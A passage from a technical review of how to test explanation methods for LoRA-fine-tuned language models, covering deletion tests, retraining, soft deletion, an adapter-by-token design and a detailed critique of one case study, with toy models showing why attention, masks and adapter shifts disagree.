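To fix this, they replace words with natural alternatives. They mask the 10 percent of tokens that an explanation method ranks highest and use an editing model to fill the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10 percent, up to half the text. A better ranking should require fewer changes.

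For the LoRA-tuned classifier, ranking tokens by gradient size required masking 32 to 36 percent of the tokens in short film reviews, compared with 44 to 46 percent for random ranking. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one, did no better than random ranking. For the off-the-shelf model, the differences were smaller, and no method consistently beat random ranking on news articles.

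Replacement also changes what the test measures. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" removes evidence for a negative label and adds evidence against it, so the output may change more than if the word were absent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editing model could exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

### Retraining and its faults

Another remedy is to let the model adapt to texts with missing words. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the highest-ranked features from every example in a dataset, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues repeated this test on three image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026). After they removed 90 percent of the features, all three gradient methods they tried looked worse than random removal.

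They argue that ROAR is at fault. The original model may have ignored some useful features, which an accurate explanation would rank low. These features remain after the top-ranked ones are removed, and the retrained model can learn to use them. Accuracy then stays high even though the explanation was correct.

Negative scores make the problem worse. If ROAR removes features from the most positive to the most negative, it leaves the strongest evidence against each label. In film reviews, this would remove "terrible" from negative reviews but keep words such as "charming", and do the reverse in positive reviews. A retrained model could then learn that "charming" indicates a negative review. Attention weights and adapter shifts avoid this problem because they are never negative, but unused information can still distort their results.

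Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest. To save time, they briefly fine-tune the existing model, and in the fastest version they change only its final classification layer. In this test, Integrated Gradients beat random selection and the simpler gradient methods on all three datasets. They take this as support for the test because theory predicts the same ranking of methods, but that argument partly assumes the ranking that an independent test should establish. In a larger test, Integrated Gradients did well on a convolutional network but barely better than random on an image transformer. All these experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method works for text.

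Keeping features is also risky when the scores come from a learned mask, because the positions of the kept tokens can encode the label, as in the experiments by Jethani and colleagues. Fine-tuning then lets the model learn to predict the label from those positions. Retraining a LoRA adapter produces a new adapter with its own shifts, so the result no longer describes the adapter under study. Updating only the final layer avoids this second problem.

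### Soft deletion and the amount of text kept

Soft deletion tests use the scores themselves as probabilities. For a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the test keeps token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. Zhao and Shan proposed two measures of this kind in 2024:

- Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, equals max(0, D₀ − D)/D₀;
- Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, equals D′/D₀.

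D is the distance between the model's output on the full text and its output on the softened text. D′ is the same distance when the test keeps each token with probability 1 − sᵢ, which mostly removes the important ones. D₀ is the distance when all embeddings are zero. Higher values are better for both measures, unlike for ordinary sufficiency, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses.

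Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures are biased because methods keep different amounts of text. The expected number of kept tokens is the sum of a method's token scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Attention kept 17 words, with a Soft-NS of 0.052, and Integrated Gradients kept 18, with a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods, all but Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words.

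Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 tokens on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 1.6 tokens without changing the order of the scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

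The tests covered two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five datasets each. Attention from the last layer beat random scores in all ten model-dataset combinations on π-Soft-NS, but in only seven on π-Soft-NC. Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models. On one model, however, that result depends on a single question-answering dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and attention averages 0.57.

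Methods generally outperformed random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank the top tokens badly or the models need more context. Either way, a test that keeps only a few top tokens may fail to separate good rankings from random ones. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that a new method does much better than others on the uncorrected measures, but part of that lead could come from keeping more text.

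The correction works poorly for hard masks, because 0 and 1 stay the same at any positive power. If a mask keeps three of 20 tokens, the fairest comparison is to set π to 0.15 for attention and adapter shifts, after rescaling the shifts to lie between 0 and 1. But 0.15 is well below the range in which Huang and Chan's methods beat random scores.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the test. In the usual version, the model recomputes its attention on the altered text, so removing one token also changes how strongly the model attends to the others. This version is closer to what a mask optimises. In the fixed version, the model reuses the attention weights from the original text, which mainly isolates the loss of the token's content and is closer to what a contribution weight describes. Both versions set embeddings to zero, so the inputs are still unnatural.

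### The adapter-by-token test

All of these tests examine one model, but an adapter shift concerns the difference between two. The two-by-two design, a standard way to test whether one factor changes the effect of another, fits this case. One factor is whether the adapter is on, and the other is whether the token is present. The analyst runs all four combinations and calculates

Δ = [f_on(x) − f_on(x without t)] − [f_off(x) − f_off(x without t)]

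where f is the chosen output, x the text and t the token. The first bracket is the token's effect in the adapted model, and the second is its effect in the base model. Their difference, Δ, is the quantity an adapter shift should track.

| | Adapter on, with token | Adapter on, without token | Adapter off, with token | Adapter off, without token | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
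| Case 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

An ordinary deletion test on the adapted model measures an effect of 0.5 for the token in both cases. In case 1, the effect in the base model is 0.1, so fine-tuning accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5. In case 2, the effect is already 0.5 in the base model. A small adapter shift would therefore be correct in case 2, but the ordinary test would count it as a failure.

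Fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on a token, which gives a negative Δ. Since adapter shifts have no sign, the analyst should compare them with the absolute value of Δ. For a text of n tokens, the test takes 2(n + 1) runs, or 202 for 100 tokens.

The choice of output scale can create or hide an effect. Suppose a token raises the log-odds of a label by 1 in both models, from 0 to 1 in the base model and from 3 to 4 in the adapted one. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in the base model but only from 0.95 to 0.98 in the adapted model. Δ is therefore −0.20 in probabilities but zero in log-odds. Log-odds are usually better when the adapted model is very confident. For a classifier that answers in words, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two label words serves the same purpose, and it works even if the base model would rarely answer with either word.

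A redundant word can also hide another word's effect, as "terrible" does with "wooden" in the film review. Without "terrible", removing "wooden" lowers the adapted model's probability by 0.25. If the same removal lowered the base model's probability by 0.05, Δ would be 0.20. Running the test both with and without the other high-ranked words reveals such cases.

Damaged text is a particular concern because it may affect the two models differently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results show how large the difference can be, although they compared two separately trained versions of Gemma, not one model with its adapter on and off. If deletion disturbs the base model more than the adapted one, Δ will include that difference even for an irrelevant token. One safeguard is to delete several neutral words from the same text and measure how far Δ is from zero. Another is to replace the token with a natural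 alternative and give both models the same edited text.

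## A study that measured all three signals on one fine-tuned model

In a September 2025 study, Wang, Chen and Kabir applied a learned mask, attention weights and adapter shift to the same model and input. They conclude that the mask and the adapter shift identified tools the model depends on, while attention weights did not. The numbers and outputs in their paper support a much narrower conclusion.

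### The model, the pipeline and the mask

Wang and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on instructions drawn from BioToolKG, a knowledge graph of bioinformatics tools they built. Their LoRA adapter has rank 8 and a scaling constant α of 32, and acts on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers. It has 6.8 million trainable parameters, about 0.085 percent of the total.

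The training loss fell below 0.05, which means the model typically gave each token of the training text a probability of about 95 percent. The model fitted that text closely, but training loss does not measure how well it answers new questions about the tools.

The test input was one small graph of a transcript assembly pipeline, a standard procedure for identifying the RNA molecules in a sample. Hisat2 matches short sequence fragments to a genome, Samtools sorts the matches, Scallop assembles them into longer transcripts, and Gffcompare compares these with known transcripts. Wang and colleagues defined the graph by hand because a pipeline generated by a language model could contain invalid links. They wrote the graph as a prompt, ran the model, and extracted the chain of tools from its answer.

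CFFTLLMExplainer, the study's program for training masks, scores each node and edge by how likely the mask is to keep it. Its stated aim is to find the smallest change to the graph that changes its meaning the most. A mask with that aim would delete important nodes, so a low score should mark an important node.

CFFTLLMExplainer trains the mask without using the language model. It uses TF-IDF similarity as a proxy for meaning, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in a wider collection. The loss combines this comparison with a penalty on the size of the graph and several smaller terms, some of which preserve part of the graph.

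Wang and colleagues also chose by hand to give tools more importance than other nodes during training, and to weight input and output edges eight times as heavily as download edges. These choices influence what the mask removes, regardless of how the language model behaves.

The second signal was the average attention each tool's name received in the prompt. The third was the embedding shift, ‖BAe‖, computed with the adapter on the query matrix.

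### The reported values

The trained mask removed Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare, among other nodes. Wang and colleagues report these values for the three tools:

| Tool | Learned mask | Average attention | Embedding shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | Removed | 0.0015 | 0.0102 |
| Samtools | Removed | 0.0015 | 0.0031 |
| Gffcompare | Removed | 0.0010 | 0.0041 |

They argue that the three tools are crucial, since the adapted model answered very differently without them, and that attention failed to reflect this. They cite the 2019 debate as earlier evidence that attention can mislead. They attribute Scallop's large shift to the training data, which centred on workflows that use Scallop. They take the shifts as a sign that the adapter encodes which parts of a pipeline matter for its task.

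Their original plan, by contrast, assumed that attention measures influence, because they expected the attention measurement to provide evidence that the mask keeps nodes with little influence. When the removed tools had low attention, they treated this as a failure of attention, although the same result could have counted against the mask.

### Recomputing the effect on the output

Wang and colleagues compare answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of tools two lists share divided by the number of distinct tools across both. Their appendix lists the tools each model named under each mask, so readers can recompute the scores.

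Both models named the same four tools when given the full graph: Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare. On the masked graph, the adapted model named Hisat2, Ballgown, Cufflinks, Ensembl, IGV, StringTie and VEP. The adapted model's two lists contain ten different tools and share only Hisat2, which gives a similarity of 0.10.

The paper reports a value of 0.1018, but no two lists this short can produce it. It also describes the second set as entirely different, although both sets contain Hisat2, and gives 0.544 as a cosine similarity in a table but as a cosine dissimilarity in the text. The reported edit distance of 6, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, matches the tools printed in the paper.

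For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the nodes with the highest attention, the nodes with the lowest attention, and random selections of nodes, edges or both. They ran each altered graph through both the base model and the adapted one. The table shows the recomputed similarity to the original four tools for the main cases and for the two random masks that changed the adapted model's answer most:

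| What the mask removed | Base model | Adapted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 0 |
| Nodes and edges chosen by the learned mask | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 0.30 |
| Nodes with the highest attention | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 1 of 7 (0.14) | 0.26 |
| Nodes with the lowest attention | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 0 |
| Random edges, first draw | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 0.20 |
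| Random nodes and edges, second draw | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 2 of 9 (0.22) | 0.28 |

The learned mask changed the adapted model's answer more than any other mask in the appendix. The eight random masks had an average score of 0.47 for the adapted model and 0.59 for the base model. But a learned mask no better than a random one would still have the lowest score of the nine about one time in nine.

Wang and colleagues say that most random masks led to only marginal changes in the tools. This somewhat understates the changes, since two of the eight masks scored 0.20 and 0.22. The mask that scored 0.20 removed only edges, so removing relations can change the answer almost as much as removing tools.

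Wang and colleagues object that the attention-based mask's effect could come from the missing nodes or from the disruption around them. The same objection applies to the learned mask, because it removes nodes and edges together.

### How much of the change comes from the adapter

The full and masked graphs, each run with the adapter on and off, provide the four results needed for an adapter-by-token test of the removed items as a group. With similarity to the original answer as the output, the calculation is

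Δ = (1.00 − 0.10) − (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

Two-thirds of the change therefore also occurs in the base model, which was not trained on the fine-tuning data. The exact split depends on what counts as a tool. The printed lists include NCBI and Ensembl, which are databases, and leaving them out raises Δ to 0.39.

Much of the change in both models occurred because Hisat2 was the only one of the four original tools still in the masked prompt. A program that just copied the tools in that prompt would return Hisat2 alone and score 1 of 4, or 0.25. The base model scored higher because it named Gffcompare, which was no longer in the prompt. The adapted model scored lower because it added six tools from outside the original pipeline.

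If the measure were instead the number of original tools that disappeared from the answer, the adapted model would lose three and the base model two. The difference is Gffcompare, which only the adapted model dropped. The appendix prints one answer per condition, so it doesn't show whether the base model would name Gffcompare again on a second run.

The added tools suggest another explanation for the difference. The adapted model named seven or eight tools under four of the masks, three of which were random, while the base model never named more than five. Fine-tuning on a large graph of tools may have made the model more likely to fill gaps in any incomplete pipeline. The adapter would still cause the difference, but the effect would not depend on Scallop, Samtools or Gffcompare in particular.

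Jaccard similarity also gives no partial credit when an answer replaces a tool with a similar one. An answer that uses StringTie or Cufflinks in place of Scallop may describe a sensible pipeline, because all three assemble transcripts. The score penalizes it as much as an answer that uses VEP, which has the different task of predicting the effects of genetic variants.

The two models gave identical answers on the full graph, which limits what any of the signals could explain. Wang and colleagues take the match to mean that fine-tuning preserved the model's understanding of the pipeline, but both models could have copied the pipeline from the prompt. Judging by the answers, the adapter had no effect on the original input and made a difference only when parts of the graph were missing.

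### Whether attention was low

Whether an average attention weight of 0.0015 is small depends on the length of the prompt. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get 0.0015 in a prompt of 667 tokens and 0.0005 in a prompt of 2,000.

Judging whether the three reported values are low or high also requires knowing how much attention goes to the first token, which averaged 71 percent in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B. If the first token took the same share in a 400-token prompt, the average across all tokens would be 0.0025, above all three reported values, but the average across the tokens after the first would be only 0.0007, below all three. The same values can therefore look low or high depending on whether the analyst includes the first token, which acts as an attention sink.

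The baseline results test this more directly, and they favour attention. Removing the nodes with the highest attention lowered the adapted model's similarity to 0.14, compared with 0.40 for the nodes with the lowest attention. The adapter's share of the change was also larger for the high-attention nodes, at 0.26 compared with 0. Each figure comes from a single answer, but the results do not fit well with the claim that attention overlooked what mattered.

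Comparing the three tools with one another can't settle the question either. Attention ties Scallop with Samtools and puts Gffcompare last, while the embedding shift puts Samtools last. The rank correlation between the two signals is zero, but with only three tokens this is almost no evidence, since even two random rankings without ties match perfectly one time in six. The mask adds no information to this comparison because it removed all three tools. Comparing the removed tools with ones that the mask kept, such as Hisat2, would help.

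### What the mask and the shift measured

A mask trained on TF-IDF similarity finds the nodes that most affect the prompt's wording. Suppose a prompt mentions Hisat2 twice, Samtools twice, Scallop three times and Gffcompare once, and all four names are equally rare. The squared counts sum to 4 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 18, and the similarity to the original prompt after a deletion is the square root of the fraction of that sum that remains. Deleting Scallop leaves a similarity of √(9/18) = 0.71, and deleting Gffcompare leaves √(17/18) = 0.97. Scallop therefore looks more important only because its name occurs more often.

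The result would be the same for the base model, the adapted model or any other language model. Wang and colleagues present this independence as an advantage that makes the explanations more general. It also means the mask takes little compute to train. The mask is best understood as a guess about which nodes matter, which they tested afterwards by running the language models on the masked graph. The changes in the answers during those runs, rather than the mask values, provide the evidence about the model.

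The embedding shift has a different problem, because in most layers the query adapter receives hidden states, not embeddings. Even in the first layer, it receives a rescaled version of the embedding e, because Llama models normalize the vector at each position before applying the query matrix. A token whose embedding has a large norm gets a high ‖BAe‖, but the rescaling would remove that advantage.

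The formula also omits the factor α/r, which is 4 for this adapter. Including it would multiply all three shifts by four without changing their order, so the omission affects only comparisons with other adapters.

Scallop's shift is more than twice that of either other tool, which is consistent with training data centred on Scallop. But it could also have other causes, for example the length of Scallop's embedding or how the software splits its name into tokens. Values for ordinary words, or for tools that rarely occur in the training data, would show whether 0.0102 is unusual. The measurement also covers only the query matrix, so it leaves out how later positions use the word "Scallop".

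### The direction of the mask

The interpretation depends on the removed nodes being the important ones. Wang and colleagues state that their mask is meant to produce a large difference in meaning and that the nodes it keeps are less critical. But minimising the total loss as printed would favour a small graph whose text remains similar to the original, which is the objective of a preserving mask.

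The loss as printed would reverse the main finding. The mask would mark Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare as dispensable, which would be consistent with their supposedly low attention. Scallop's large embedding shift would then conflict with the other two signals.

Wang and colleagues report that the difference in meaning grew during training. If training starts close to the full graph, however, the difference would grow under either objective, because removing anything makes the text less similar.

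The weights are more informative, and they suggest that the code rewarded difference in meaning after all. The meaning term has a weight of 400, and the penalty for keeping a node has a weight of 0.1. If the difference in meaning is a number between 0 and 1, a deletion that raised it by only 0.05 would add 20 to the loss of a preserving mask. Removing the node would lower the loss by only 0.1, plus perhaps 2 for each input or output edge removed with it. Training a preserving mask with these weights would therefore probably not delete three of the four tools.

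Even then, the result would not quite be the intended deleting mask, which needs a penalty on what it removes. The size penalty in the paper instead favours a smaller graph, and Wang and colleagues report that the graph became steadily sparser during training. If the code also rewarded a difference in meaning, both main terms favoured deletion, and only the terms that protect parts of the graph opposed it. The three tools might then be part of a much larger deleted set than was needed to change the text. The training code would show which signs Wang and colleagues used.

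The printed noise term has a less serious error. Wang and colleagues add a single Gumbel draw to each node's trainable number instead of the usual difference between two. A single draw is above zero with probability 1 − 1/e, so an undecided node stays 63 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Training can compensate by lowering the node's number, and the error doesn't necessarily change which nodes the mask removes. But a node with a displayed mask value of 0.5 may not have had an even chance of staying during training.

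### What the study supports and what a repeat would need

Wang and colleagues describe the work as a case study, label their findings "Initial Results", and call the first experiment preliminary evidence. They show that the base and adapted models gave different answers on one altered pipeline, although the two models had given the same answer on the complete one. They also made their work easy to check by running both models on every altered graph, matching the number of deletions, and printing the resulting lists of tools.

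Elsewhere the paper makes the stronger claims that the mask is a precise and faithful method for interpreting fine-tuned models and that LoRA adapters encode structural biases the mask can reveal. One pipeline with one answer per condition cannot establish either claim, particularly when a random mask produced almost the same difference between the two models.

A repeat would need changes at several points:

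- Use many pipelines, including some that do not involve Scallop, and run each prompt several times. Comparing the learned mask with 99 random masks of the same size and type would reduce the chance of a lucky first place from one in nine to one in 100.
- Train the mask against the adapted model's own output, and state whether a value of 1 means "keep" or "delete". A second mask, trained against the base model, would show whether the choice of nodes depends on fine-tuning at all.
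- Delete one tool at a time with the adapter on and off, and record the log-probabilities that both models give to the original tool names. These can change even when the printed list does not, so they might also reveal an effect of the adapter on the full graph.
- Report attention as a multiple of the even share, with and without the first token, for the tools that the mask kept as well as for those it removed.
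- Measure the matrix shift from the hidden states that the adapter receives, at the key and value matrices as well as the query matrix.

A further experiment could test Wang and colleagues' explanation of the Scallop result. If the training data caused the large shift, an adapter trained on similar workflows with StringTie in place of Scallop should shift StringTie the most.

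## What it means when the signals disagree

Attention weights, masks and adapter shifts can disagree about a token's importance even when all three are measured correctly. A made-up model with a known rule shows how.

### A toy model with a known answer

Suppose a network reads five tokens, S, A, B, C and D, and gives the text a score of

max(a, b) + c

Each letter is 1 if its token is in the text and 0 if it is not. The full text scores 2. A and B are duplicated evidence, because either one alone makes max(a, b) equal 1. Deleting only A or only B doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it by 1. Deleting C also lowers it by 1. S and D never affect the score.

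The smallest sets of tokens that preserve the score are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the smallest set whose deletion lowers it is {C}. Because the first two sets are equally good, a mask trained to preserve the score can select either one, depending on the random seed.

The table adds invented attention weights, which come from the last position in the last layer, and invented matrix shifts at one value matrix.

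| Token | Attention weight | Preserving mask, run 1 | Preserving mask, run 2 | Deleting mask | Matrix shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | Drops | Drops | Leaves | 0.02 |
| A | 0.16 | Keeps | Drops | Leaves | 0.04 |
| B | 0.16 | Drops | Keeps | Leaves | 0.04 |
| C | 0.04 | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes | 0.03 |
| D | 0.04 | Drops | Drops | Leaves | 0.45 |

S is an attention sink, so its high attention is not evidence that the score depends on it. The other four tokens share the remaining 0.40 of the attention. An even split would give each of them 0.10, so A and B, at 0.16 each, receive high attention. In run 1, B therefore resembles S, with high attention and no other sign of importance. But the score depends equally on A and B, and the mask happened to keep A.

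In this network, C matters most but receives almost no attention in the last layer, because an earlier layer has already copied C's content to the last position. D has by far the largest shift, but the adapter moves it in a direction that no later layer uses.

Adding tokens to an empty text gives a different result from deleting them from the full text. A, B and C each raise the score from 0 to 1 when added alone, so adding tokens one at a time finds all three, while single deletions find only C. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same logic for the connections between a model's internal components. It calls a component an OR gate if any one input is enough, an AND gate if it needs all of them, and an ADDER gate if it sums them. In the toy model, A and B feed an OR gate, and an ADDER gate combines the result with C.

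Chen and colleagues prove that removing parts from an intact model cannot recover every input of an OR gate, and that restoring parts to a corrupted model cannot recover every input of an AND gate. The phrase "not good" works like an AND gate because neither word alone expresses the criticism. They call a set complete if removing it leaves nothing that contributes to the output. In the toy model, the complete set is {A, B, C}, but the deleting mask finds only {C} because deletion can stop as soon as the score has fallen.

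### Eight combinations of high and low

In the next table, a token has high attention if it receives more than an even share. For tokens other than a sink, the even share is calculated after excluding the attention that goes to the sink. A token has high mask importance if a preserving mask keeps it, and a high shift if its matrix shift is well above that of ordinary words in the same text. The adapter-by-token test compares the effect of deleting a token with the adapter on and with it off.

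| Attention | Mask | Shift | Likeliest explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Fine-tuning changed how the model uses the token, or the base model already relied on it and the shift is incidental | Adapter-by-token test |
| High | High | Low | The base model already had the skill, or the adapter changed the position that reads the token | Adapter-by-token test |
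| High | Low | High | Fine-tuning taught the model to use the token, but another token supplies the same evidence here | Delete the other strong tokens, then repeat the adapter-by-token test |
| High | Low | Low | A sink, duplicated evidence, or a token that cancels another | Contribution weight, then deletion in pairs |
| Low | High | High | The adapter changed content that another position picks up early, or made the token's value vector longer | Contribution weight, then blocking attention to the token in groups of layers |
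| Low | High | Low | An earlier layer copied the content, or the mask exploits damaged text | Blocking attention in groups of layers, then deleting the token from the full text |
| Low | Low | High | The output ignores the shift, or the shift matters only on other inputs | Switch the adapter off at that token, on this text and on texts like the training data |
| Low | Low | Low | The model does not use the token, or the mask dropped a duplicate | Delete it together with similar tokens |

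The thresholds between high and low are arbitrary, so tokens near them need no special explanation.

### High attention but low mask importance

When only attention is high, the contribution weight helps identify a sink, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that sinks supply far less of a layer's output than their attention suggests. If the contribution is also high, deleting tokens in pairs can show whether two tokens duplicate each other's evidence or cancel each other out. If they are duplicates, the output changes only when both are deleted. If they cancel, deleting one usually changes the output, and deleting the other as well restores it.

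Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give an example of scores cancelling out in a rule-based model that rates beer reviews. The model adds its scores for appearance, smell and taste and caps the total at 1. One review mentions an "amazing appearance" (1), a "good smell" (0.6) and a "bad taste" (−0.6), so the total is 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" alone give the same total, so a mask that preserves the score would drop smell and taste, although the model counted both.

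Deleting one word at a time gives an incomplete picture of this review too. Deleting "good" lowers the score to 0.4. Deleting "bad" raises the sum to 1.6, but the score is capped at 1, so the word seems to have no effect. If "good" has already been deleted, however, deleting "bad" raises the score from 0.4 to 1.

Language models also use some tokens to make an answer less likely. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, which the model lists one after another. It finds that in the deeper layers, attention to the answers already given lowers their scores. An earlier answer can therefore receive attention that keeps the model from repeating it. An analyst can detect this by deleting the earlier answer's token and recording the probability of both that answer and the next one.

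How a model uses a token can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a graph as special tokens instead of written-out text. These tokens receive attention in all layers, but how the models use them varies with the instruction. One model, LLaGA, classified 84 percent of graph nodes correctly with its original instruction, averaged over four datasets. When the instruction used broader category names, accuracy fell to 14 percent with the same graph tokens. Attention to a token therefore does not guarantee that the model can use its content for the task in the prompt.

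If attention and adapter shift are both high but the mask drops the token, the model may have learned during fine-tuning to use the token in a way that isn't needed for this text. "Wooden" in the invented film review is close to this case, because it has its full effect only when "terrible" is removed. If deleting the token has no effect, whatever else is deleted with it, the shift is probably in a direction that doesn't affect the output, even though a head attends to the token.

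### High mask importance but low attention

The last position can stop attending to a token once another position carries that token's content. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this in Gemma-2 2B using prompts with several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, before a question. They cut the connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values that pass along it with ones from a prompt of random words.

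In the lower layers, each example's output position gathered information from its input. The last position then gathered information from the outputs, mostly in the middle and upper layers. With ten examples, networks of connections with no direct path from the example inputs to the last position kept at least 90 percent of the full model's accuracy on all five tasks. The model still relied on the inputs, since corrupting the information they passed on made it fail completely in the simplest network, where each input could reach the answer only through its own output.

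These results show that the last position does not need to read the example inputs directly, but it may still give them considerable attention. Low average attention does not prove that information was copied early, either. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) lets only a limited range of layers attend to a name that the model has to copy. Layers in the second half were enough to extract the name. Two separate groups of these layers contributed the most, although they also needed early layers to attend to the same position. An average over all layers could hide strong attention in just a few of them.

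Another possibility is that other components of the model select the tokens. Lopardo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues in which a transformer can solve a counting task in two ways, one using an attention pattern that hardly depends on the tokens.

Sometimes the signals disagree because the mask is misleading. For the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", a second rule-based model by Camburu and colleagues scores only the taste and links each judgement to the nearest aspect. A mask that keeps only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" preserves the score, because without "smell" that "amazing" attaches to the taste. In the full text, it describes the smell and has no effect on the score. Deleting only the first "amazing" from the full text reveals the error, because the taste score falls. It would not fall if the two words were duplicates.

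When mask importance and adapter shift are high but attention is low, the adapter may have changed the token's value vector without changing how strongly any head attends to it. For example, if a token has an attention weight of 0.05 and the adapter increases the length of its value vector from 1 to 6, the token adds a vector of length 0.30 to the head's output instead of 0.05. Its contribution weight would usually show this change. If the contribution at the last position is also small, the changed content probably reaches the output through another position. Blocking attention to the token in different groups of layers, with the adapter on and then off, shows where this happens and whether fine-tuning affected it.

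### When only the adapter shift differs

When a token has high attention and mask importance but a low adapter shift, this often indicates that the model is using a skill it had before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing abilities instead of creating new ones. These studies make the explanation plausible before any particular case is examined, but a low shift alone cannot confirm it.

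The adapter may have changed the position that reads the token. Suppose it alters the query at the last position so that the attention weight of "terrible" rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The word's key, value and hidden state stay the same, so the matrix shift at "terrible" is zero even though fine-tuning is responsible for most of the word's effect. The adapter-by-token test detects this, because deleting "terrible" changes the adapted model's output much more than the base model's.

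A high shift with low attention and low mask importance can be a side effect of training on other texts. Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including 20 that they had trained on false facts about topics such as baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between the two versions' hidden states at the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the model's hidden states made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. The shift therefore contained information about the fine-tuning even when measured on unrelated text.

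They then tested whether the models used the shift. At every position, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved two models' predictions and slightly worsened the third's, by about as much as the same replacement along a comparison direction did. This suggests that for the two models that improved, the shift was useful on the fine-tuning data but mildly harmful on web text.

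Given this result, an analyst can also refine the measurement by subtracting the average hidden-state difference on unrelated texts before measuring a token's shift, which removes the part that all texts share. The correction matters most for narrow training, because broad chat training left little or no trace in these experiments. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts also weakened the traces considerably.

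### Three kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements come from bad measurement, such as when averaging across heads hides the only head that attends to a token. Some occur because more than one explanation is valid, as with {A, C} and {B, C} in the toy model. Others remain even when every value is correct and stable, because the signals measure different things.

Sarpong and Commey propose an order for investigating disagreements between methods that divide a prediction among its input features. The analyst first checks that the methods explain the same output in the same units, then compares their baselines and what each means by an absent feature. Next, the analyst estimates each method's error by comparing it with a run of the same method that uses more computation. The analyst should report a disagreement only if everything matches. *GRANITE* (2026) also defines disagreement narrowly,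 counting two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in how they mask features or handle feature interactions.

Attention weights, masks and adapter shifts can never meet these conditions, because they measure different things by design. For these signals, the following order is more useful:

1. Confirm that the signals refer to the same text, units and adapted model, and that the mask was fitted to the output in question.
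2. Check each measurement. Look at attention with and without the sink, and by layer as well as on average. Run the model on the text that the mask keeps, and try a second filler for the hidden tokens.
3. Repeat the mask with several random seeds. If two runs keep different tokens but the masks are equally small and preserve the output equally well, the explanation is not unique.
4. Treat the remaining differences as answers to different questions, and use the tests in the table of eight combinations to find their cause.

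The repeated runs also help to distinguish bad optimisation from duplicated evidence. In the toy model, a run that returns {A, B, C} has failed to find a smallest mask, and a run that returns {A, B} has failed to preserve the score, so neither is a valid alternative to {A, C}. But several runs with the same result do not prove that it is unique, because training may keep reaching the same solution even when others exist. Deleting the kept tokens and fitting the mask again can uncover another.

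The measurements come first because errors in them can look like any of the patterns in the table. Checking for alternative masks before the adapter-by-token test also keeps an analyst from basing an explanation of fine-tuning on a token that the mask kept by chance.

### Three ways to respond

Disagreement is a routine problem for people who use explanation methods. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84 percent said they encountered it in their daily work.

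One response is to treat disagreement as information about the model. Camburu and colleagues support this with a rule that scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7, and the smallest set of words sufficient for that score contains only "nice". Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. Together, the two explanations show that "nice" alone produces the score and that "good" would affect it if "nice" were absent.

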